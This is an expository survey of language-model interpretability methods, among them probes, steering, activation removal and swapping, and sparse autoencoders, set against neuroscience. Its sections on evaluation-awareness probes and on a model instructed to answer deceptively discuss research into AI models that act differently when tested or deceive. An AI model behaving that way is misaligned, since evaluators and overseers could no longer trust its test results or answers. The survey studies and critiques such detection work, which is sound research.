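Researchers have perfect access to every computation in an artificial network, such as a language model, but only noisy and limited access to brains (*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, 2025). They also know the network's weights in advance and can reproduce experiments on it perfectly (*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

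| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can record | A sample of neurons, or voxels that pool many thousands of them | Every activation |
| Response to a repeated input | Varies | Identical |
| Downstream connections | Mostly unknown | Known exactly |
| Changes to activity | Hard to confine to the intended cells | Possible at any point |

Complete recordings remove the measurement problem of fMRI decoding, because a probe reads the same activations that the next layer receives. They also leave no unrecorded part of the layer that could hold information that a probe fails to find.

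A language model's activations repeat exactly when it is given the same input, so researchers don't have to deal with trial-to-trial noise or measure how that noise is correlated across cells. But exact repetition also makes decoding easier to over-interpret. Noise in a brain hides very small differences between conditions, whereas in a model even a difference of one part in a million is the same on every run, and a probe can multiply it by a large weight. Variation between inputs limits the probe instead, because two sentences with the same label differ in many other ways.

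Researchers can answer some questions about readout in a language model by calculation, because they know the downstream weights. They can look up the weights of every attention head and check whether a given direction affects its inputs, whereas the experimenter in the earlier two-neuron example had no way to know a downstream cell's weights. The difficulty is that many later components read the same vector, and each one's output affects those after it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that researchers can know every part of a network without understanding the whole.

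Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used the known weights to quantify the difference between decodability and use. For each activation vector, they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction of small change that would most affect the model's error in predicting the next token. They then measured the share of the squared gradient in the directions a probe reads. If a probe reads *k* of *d* directions, a random set of *k* directions would capture *k*/*d* of the squared gradient on average. They expressed the measured share as the number of doublings above this baseline, so 4% against a baseline of 1% counts as 2. They then subtracted the same figure for a probe trained on random labels and called the result Concept Energy.

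They applied this to 12 properties in two models from the Pythia family, which comes with saved copies from throughout training. Selectivity usually rose and then levelled off, but for several properties Concept Energy peaked early and then fell, or peaked more than once. The first peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. A property can therefore stay just as decodable while accounting for a smaller share of the model's sensitivity. A falling share doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the property, because its predictions may have become sensitive to many other things. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, not what would happen if the information were removed.

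Three of the neuroscientists' problems remain in full:

- **Correlated properties.** Text is full of them. Topic goes with vocabulary, vocabulary with style and style with source, and a probe can use whichever is easiest to read.
- **Separability in many dimensions.** A vector in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, so by Cover's theorem a linear probe can fit any labels for several thousand training examples in general position.
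- **Leftover information.** Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information from earlier processing that later layers never read. The residual stream makes this likely because nothing clears it automatically.

Ravichander and colleagues, whose experiment Belinkov describes, directly tested whether probes can detect information that a model does not use. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Running such a test in an animal would require control over everything it had ever learned.

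### A probe that learned the format of a test

Researchers want to know whether language models can tell when someone is testing them, because test results are unreliable if a model behaves differently during tests. One way to look for this "evaluation awareness" is to train a linear probe to separate test questions from ordinary user messages. Such probes can be almost perfectly accurate. But test questions also look different from user messages, since they often have a fixed layout and lettered answers.

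*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format. Devbunova started with a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on questions from three well-known benchmarks and on real users' opening messages of similar length. She then had another model rewrite user messages as benchmark questions without mentioning a test. The fourth set was opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark made of conversations, which represented test prompts that look casual. The table gives the share of each set that a probe at layer 24 classified as a test, and the results for a second probe trained on all four sets.

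| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from the conversation benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user messages | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe had learned the format, classifying nearly all of the rewritten user messages as tests and none of the casual test prompts. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than style. The pattern held at every layer that Devbunova reports. Earlier probes for evaluation awareness had worked on new datasets, but those datasets rarely separated tests from their usual format. A control task would not have exposed the problem either, because a probe that relies on format can still do badly on random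 labels and so appear highly selective.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the answer, but this is less certain. Its held-out prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, and all of the casual held-out prompts came from MuTual. The probe could have learned to recognise lines from MuTual rather than to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests as ordinary use. Perhaps the model doesn't represent these prompts as tests, or perhaps the second probe had only learned to tell the collections apart. Devbunova doesn't claim that the model lacks evaluation awareness, and the experiment covers only one model.

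If two properties always occur together in a dataset, more analysis of the same data can't show which one a probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems (abduction means choosing the best explanation). Its accuracy on held-out problems was 100%. The researchers then subtracted from the activations whatever they could predict from a problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format.

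But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a problem's source and its kind of reasoning were the same label. Subtracting one was bound to remove the other, even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. The original 100% also doesn't show which of the two the probe detected. To tell them apart, Sahoo and colleagues would have needed several kinds of reasoning from each source.

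## Testing what a language model relies on by changing its activations

Belinkov observes that early probing studies largely assumed that a language model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers can test this assumption by changing a model's activations partway through its computation and seeing how the output changes.

### Removing, adding and swapping

The three basic operations act along a direction *v*, a vector of length 1 that often comes from a probe's weights. For an activation vector *h*, the weighted sum *h*·*v* measures how much of *h* lies along *v*.

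- **Removal** sets that amount to zero: *h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*
- **Addition** shifts it by a fixed amount *λ*: *h* → *h* + *λv*
- **Swapping** replaces it with the amount from another input, whose vector is *h*′: *h* → *h* + (*h*′·*v* − *h*·*v*)*v*

The later layers then run on the altered vector. Take *h* = (5, 0), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h*′ = (2, 6):

| Operation | New vector | Amount along *v* |
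|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Removal | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Addition, with *λ* = 2 | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Swapping | (6.8, 2.4) | 6 |

Addition, removal and swapping all leave the part of the vector at right angles to *v* unchanged. Addition, often called steering, tests whether shifting the vector along *v* changes the output, whatever amount of *v* was there before. Removal and swapping test whether the output depends on that original amount. Removal sets the amount to zero, which can be an unusual value, for example if the amount is always between 8 and 12. Swapping uses an amount that a real input produced.

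### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined probing with removal. They reasoned that if a model uses a property to predict words, removing the property should make its predictions worse. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property along another. So they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

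They applied this to the final vectors of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any directions were removed, it predicted 94% of words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
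| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but apparently unused at this stage. Removing them did no harm, although BERT might already have used them in earlier layers. BERT does appear to use broad part of speech, the clearest such case, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors destroys almost everything, whichever directions they are.

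Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they tested only six properties and raw accuracy doesn't account for how easy each one is to guess. The probe for types of name scored highest, but it was only 7 points better than guessing. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beat guessing gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy, though this isn't statistically significant with only six properties. Belinkov's review cites evidence on both sides, including a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to agree with the properties that were easier to extract.

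The result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, whereas in training a mask usually hides it. With the word masked, BERT was right 57.7% of the time. Removing information about where phrases end from its activations lowered this to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it can't see the word.

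### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Decodability is Not Causality* which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". An existing probe could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the activations at layer 20.

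The researchers split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one on average.

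They then removed groups of features by subtracting each feature's contribution:

*h* → *h* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random groups flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

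Some of that gap arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Removing the features that ranked highest on sensitivity alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, perhaps because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and removing a feature is a large change.

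The probe was also a better guide than these figures suggest. Ranking features by direction ignores how strongly they are active. Another method, which did not use the model's answers, selected the few features that contributed most to the probe's output, taking their activity into account. Removing 16 of these flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). The probe's direction does affect the answers, so the failure lies in ranking features by the geometry of the probe's weights.

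It is less certain that the features carry information about truth. In one test, the model initially answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 answers from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model might have lost evidence that the statements were true, but removing features that only favour the word "True" could produce the same shift. The main experiment also covers only one model and one layer.

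### Concepts that are easy to decode but hard to steer

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" or "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". For each larger category, they derived a direction from the way a model's early activations for an item affect its later activations for the category. They then tested the directions in two ways. For decoding, they checked whether the correct category's direction gave the largest weighted sum. For steering, they subtracted the original category's direction and added another's:

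*h* → *h* + *β*‖*h*‖(*v*_new − *v*_old)

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and *β* sets the strength. After "Paris is part of", for example, they would subtract "part of France" and add "part of Germany" at every layer. The change succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. They tested items from branches of the hierarchy that they had not used for fitting. The table gives the share of successes in decoding and steering for two of the four models:

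| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoding, steering | Qwen3 14B: decoding, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.46 |
| Persons | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.85, 0.25 |
| Organisms | 0.90, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.12 |
| Locations | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.58, 0.12 |

The two tests have different standards for success, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.25 means little by itself. The comparison between models is more informative. For organisms, decoding was only slightly worse in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but steering worked less than a fifth as often. Qwen3 14B must still use information about what kind of organism something is, because the researchers kept only items that it had classified correctly in a multiple-choice test. The directions they found aren't an effective way to change that information.

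Directions fitted in one domain often worked for decoding categories in another, but rarely for steering them. A researcher who tested only decoding might have concluded that the model uses one general format for all hierarchies.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a gap in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. Linear probes were almost perfect from the first point, 1,000 training steps, when the larger models' answers were still close to chance. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of random directions. Adding the direction made the answer worse in four early cases and better in one.

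No lasting effect appeared by the end of training, although the paper's title suggests that directions first become readable and later gain an effect. The four harmful cases are also weak evidence, because about two of 48 results would pass the same threshold by chance. These cases may partly reflect unnatural activations. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a push of one unit along the probe's direction was 26 times the typical amount at step 1,000 (0.038) and less than half the typical amount at the end of training (2.16).

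The finding of no effect is more consistent, and Xun reports that stronger pushes did not change it. But decoding was near-perfect so early in training that the probes may have picked up on something obvious in the prompts. If so, the study provides little evidence about information that a model has to work out. A smaller replication with OLMo-2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

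### Directions that do control behaviour

Some of these studies also had clear successes. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' directions changed the preferred category in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of equal size. Some edits also changed related facts consistently. After the researchers changed only the country of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia as the city's region and Africa to Asia as its continent.

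The effects of such edits don't seem to spread step by step from country to region to continent. In tests where all three should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent often changed when the country did not.

Steering can also affect long texts. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether the next event in a story would change relationships between characters. They added the probe's direction while OLMo-3.1-32B wrote 100 stories, and subtracted it for another 100. At high strengths, adding it raised the share of such events and subtracting it lowered the share, with some loss of quality. The probes were more accurate on Gemma, but steering Gemma didn't give comparable control in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. The strengths that worked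 in OLMo were 16 and 32 times the standard deviation of natural variation along the direction, so the result shows that the direction can control the story, but not that OLMo normally uses it to plan stories.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model depends on a direction. The researchers studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. Their direction was the difference between the average starting vectors of its text tokens and its image tokens, which is simpler than a trained probe. Removing this direction from a single layer while the model read only text reduced its accuracy on following written navigation directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. In LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text,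 removing the same direction lowered accuracy on the navigation task by only 2 points.

None of 101 random directions matched the effect. Removing a direction along which activations are large can do more damage because it changes more, so Zhang and colleagues also tested directions whose removal took away as much activity. Removing these did not selectively harm the navigation task. This is good evidence that the model relies on something along the original direction for spatial reasoning. It is less clear what that is, since the direction separates text from images and the researchers did not derive it from spatial information.

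Two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, process images differently when interpreting them than when generating them. Probes could decode spatial information from the activations involved in interpretation, but removing the corresponding directions harmed performance in general. Only directions from image generation selectively affected spatial tasks.

### The neuroscientists' objections

Amnesic probing can leave a property in place because it removes only what a linear probe can find. If a property depends on whether two numbers have the same sign, for example, linear probes may fail to detect it. The method would then remove nothing, and a later layer could still compute the property. A model that performs normally after a removal may therefore still be using the property.

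Removing a property can also damage others. If two properties have directions with a cosine of 0.8, removing the first leaves only 36% of the signal along the second. Elazar and colleagues checked for this damage by giving BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully after they removed broad part of speech, but only to 74% after they removed grammatical relations, so the second removal had also destroyed other information. Even full recovery doesn't rule out other damage, because the labels and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been removed.

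Backup pathways can also complicate these tests, as they did when researchers silenced areas of monkeys' brains. A language model's weights are fixed during the tests, so it can't learn to compensate, but other parts may take over automatically. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has attention heads that copy a name into the answer and others that act as backups. In a model called Emu3, Zhang and colleagues found two separate groups of layers where removal had very similar effects, which suggests that the model holds redundant copies. The effects of removing several features can also cancel out. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the extra features pushed the answer the other way.

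Unnatural activations are harder to rule out. Even a swap can produce one. The amount it inserts comes from a real input, but the rest of the vector comes from the original input, and the two may never occur together naturally.

### Whether a swap can open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such combinations can make a swap work for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input, *x*, to its output:

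*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)  and  output = 0 × *h₁* + 2 × *h₂* + 1 × *h₃*

The first unit is disconnected. It holds *x* but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant. It could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries *x* to the output. Let the original input be 1 and the other input be 5, so the vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5):

| Direction of the swap | New vector | Output |
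|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the combined direction has the same effect on the output as swapping the third unit, although the third unit still holds 1. The inputs differ along the combined direction because of the first unit. The swap also moves the second unit to 2, a value it never normally has, and this changes the output. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores *x* along the combined direction and reads it from there.

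The danger is greatest when researchers search for directions that produce the desired output. For example, *MIB* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as adjusting a set of directions until swapping activations along them makes the model's output match what a hypothesis about its computation predicts.

Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then stop after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". They looked for a direction that signals which name came first. A successful swap should make "John" the more likely answer. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden units of that layer's small network, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Those 3,072 units feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 directions in their activity are disconnected.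 For the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if three important attention heads could not read it.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the small network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the small network's hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
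| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the small network, as the example predicts, but most of the effect remained in the residual stream. The residual-stream direction also closely matched the one that most affected the later attention heads, and the researchers identified earlier heads that write to it. They conclude that the method can find both real and illusory directions.

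In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how the network's activations are arranged. They point out that natural activity often varies along disconnected directions, so a good explanation may include such a direction.

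They make this point with the third unit in the example, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right explanation. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the correct direction would also count as an illusion. That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect. If both vectors are rescaled to length 1, as the swapping formula requires, both keep 100%, because the network has a single output and the swap replaces it completely. Either way, the test can't show which explanation is better in this example. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the small network has 768 outputs.

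Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because they think a method that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to locate anything. A model that is almost undecided can lose half of its slight preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a consistent partial effect matters, because several parts of a network often contribute to an answer. In another experiment, they fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force the desired answer and would probably not work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentences for testing.

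The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the small network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the small network might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they found an even more effective direction after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. Finding an effective direction with this kind of search is therefore poor evidence that the small network learned to use the information. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which other pathways can't bypass as easily, and checking which parts of the model write to the direction and read from it.

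### "Encodes", "can be steered by" and "relies on"

The three-unit network also shows why researchers need to distinguish three claims about a model:

| Unit | Encodes *x* | Can steer the output | The network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To show that a model **encodes** a property, a researcher needs a probe that succeeds on held-out inputs where the property doesn't always occur with other properties the probe is likely to be detecting instead. Sakata and colleagues' evidence meets this standard for kinds of organism in Qwen3 14B. Their directions worked on new branches of the hierarchy and failed when the researchers shuffled the categories.

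A model **can be steered by** a direction if adding it to the activations changes the output in the predicted way, more than random directions of equal size do, while the output remains coherent. The direction may carry no information in normal use, and the added change may be far larger than any that occurs naturally. OLMo's stories support the claim that it can be steered in this sense for events that change relationships.

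To show that a model relies on information along a direction, a researcher needs evidence about the model's normal operation. Removing the natural signal should impair the behaviour that depends on it, and swapping in the signal from another input should change the behaviour to match that input. These effects should be larger than those of control changes of the same size, and unrelated abilities should survive. A swap can activate a pathway that is normally dormant, so the researcher also needs evidence that earlier parts of the model write the signal and later parts read it. The residual-stream direction for the order of names in GPT-2 comes closest to meeting this standard. If removing the signal has no effect, the model may still rely on the information, because it may have another copy.

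## Sparse autoencoders as sparse coding for language models

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, unlike probes, which can only find properties that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. They describe a language model's activations as sums of a few patterns from a large learned set, much as Olshausen and Field described patches of photographs. Researchers call these patterns features, and many hope that they are the units the model computes with. So far, researchers have much better evidence that the features describe the activations than that the model uses them.

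### From image patches to activations

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. For an activation vector *h*,

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

The first line is the encoder. It turns the vector into a list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces any negative strength with zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each column of *D* by the strength of one feature and adds up the results, plus a constant vector *c*. The columns correspond to Olshausen and Field's basis functions. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* together to minimise

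‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

This is Olshausen and Field's objective applied to activations instead of images. The columns of *D* have a fixed length of 1, which serves the same purpose as rescaling the basis functions in their algorithm. Many newer versions limit the number of active features directly. A "TopK" autoencoder, for example, keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

The other change is that a sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, whereas Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best ones for each image. Researchers call the single-pass method amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how far the resulting code falls short of the best possible one. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation. *Compute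 Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the simple encoder described above must leave a gap, even where a search could recover the true code.

The earlier example with two pixels shows what a single pass can miss. Its basis functions were *φ₁* = (1, 0), *φ₂* = (0, 1) and *φ₃* = (0.71, 0.71). An encoder can get the first two units right for the four images below by giving them the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The third unit should respond to (1, 1) and (2, 2) but not to (3, 0) or (0, 3). Before the ReLU, its value is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and no weighted sum can separate these two pairs of images, because they have the same midpoint. The encoder therefore has to compromise:

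| Image | Sparse code | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1.41 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1, 1, 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 2.83 | 0, 0, 2.83 | 2, 2, 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 2.12 | 3, 0, 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 2.12 | 0, 3, 0 |

With encoder A, the third unit responds too often, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 0) as (4.5, 1.5). With encoder B, the decoder rebuilds all four images perfectly, but the third unit never responds. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction would choose B and miss the "both pixels lit" pattern in the images.

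Keeping only the largest strength makes plain filtering give the right code in these four cases, but not in general. The sparse code for (3, 1) is 2, 0, 1.41, while plain filtering gives 3, 1, 2.83. Keeping the top two of the filtered strengths picks the right units at the wrong strengths, so the decoder produces (5, 2) instead of (3, 1).

### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect sparse coding to work on language models. It holds that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. This works only if few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. When one is active at strength 1, the vector's dot product is 1 with that feature's direction and −0.5 with each of the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative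 values to zero. When all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the vector is zero, just as it is when none are active.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) connects this hypothesis to neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose an activation vector of *M* numbers is a linear mixture of *N* features, of which at most *K* are active. A search can then recover the features with high probability if *M* is larger than roughly *K* log(*N*/*K*).

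In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a million features and 100 active at once, a sparse-coding search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000, so a weighted sum may be unable to read a feature accurately even if the feature always adds the same direction to the activations. This is a reason to prefer sparse coding to linear probes, but it also raises doubt about whether the model uses all the features that a search can recover. The model's later layers also start with weighted sums, so they may be unable to read all of those features in one step.

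The theory also requires the mixture to be linear, even though the network is nonlinear. To support this, Klindt and colleagues use identifiability theory, which studies when data and a training objective determine the underlying variables. One theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a network that classifies as well as possible represents the variables behind its inputs as a linear mixture. In one of their examples, an image network's response to an elephant plus its response to a pink ball roughly equals its response to a picture of both. But they acknowledge that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, whereas superposition involves more variables than dimensions.

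Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that if a network has fewer dimensions than its labels depend on, the best representation is generally nonlinear. A sparse autoencoder would then assume the wrong model. Sparse coding can still recover more variables than dimensions if the labels depend on only a limited number of combinations of them, the variables are sparse, and no two sparse sets give the same combinations. They report that results from language models and recordings of macaque IT support their predictions, but the theorem can't show that language in general meets these conditions.

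### Different features from the same data

If the features belong to the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The figure was 42% for a smaller pair trained on Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a "pragmatically useful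 decomposition" of the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features were more reproducible in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure may be higher partly because their autoencoders were smaller and their matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable features harmed both reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

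The unstable features had different directions in different runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same flat map using different pairs of axes. In such a region, the data may not favour one set of features over another.

Two sparse autoencoders can learn the same directions and still encode an input differently. With the three basis functions held fixed, one could encode (1, 1) with the first two units and the other with the third, and both would rebuild it perfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen in general. It calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same strengths for every input, apart from the order and sign of the features.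 The table shows how close several versions came to this on Pythia-160M. Overlap is the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| And a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
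| And a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the five-step encoder made the overlap almost perfect (0.997 in the simpler test). On real activations, it gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training the encoder rather than to its design. Reconstruction error was a poor predictor of whether another run would find the same features.

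### Bringing back the search

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried replacing the encoder with a search like Olshausen and Field's, using artificial data with known features. They kept the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned and searched for the best strengths for each input. This didn't close the gap, because many of the directions were wrong. The same search was nearly perfect when it used the true directions.

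Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found that the benefit of searching for feature strengths depends on how well the autoencoder has learned the directions. A standard autoencoder learned them well when there were about 3,000 true features, and the search raised the correlation between recovered and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With about 12,000 features, it learned the directions poorly, and the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. They therefore ran the search throughout training, alternating between strengths and directions as Olshausen and Field had done. They also added a step that corrects strengths the sparsity penalty has shrunk, and another penalty on active features that are too similar. This method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

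The similarity between runs averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for strengths across two vision models and two small language models. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of them on each measure. The search also makes training require more computation, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

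Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right. Principal component analysis finds the same directions every time, yet the directions it finds in photographs look nothing like the receptive fields of V1 cells. Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of the true features in their artificial data, but they built that data as a sparse linear mixture.

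Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual scores are a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the true features. They packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders found were almost all among the most common.

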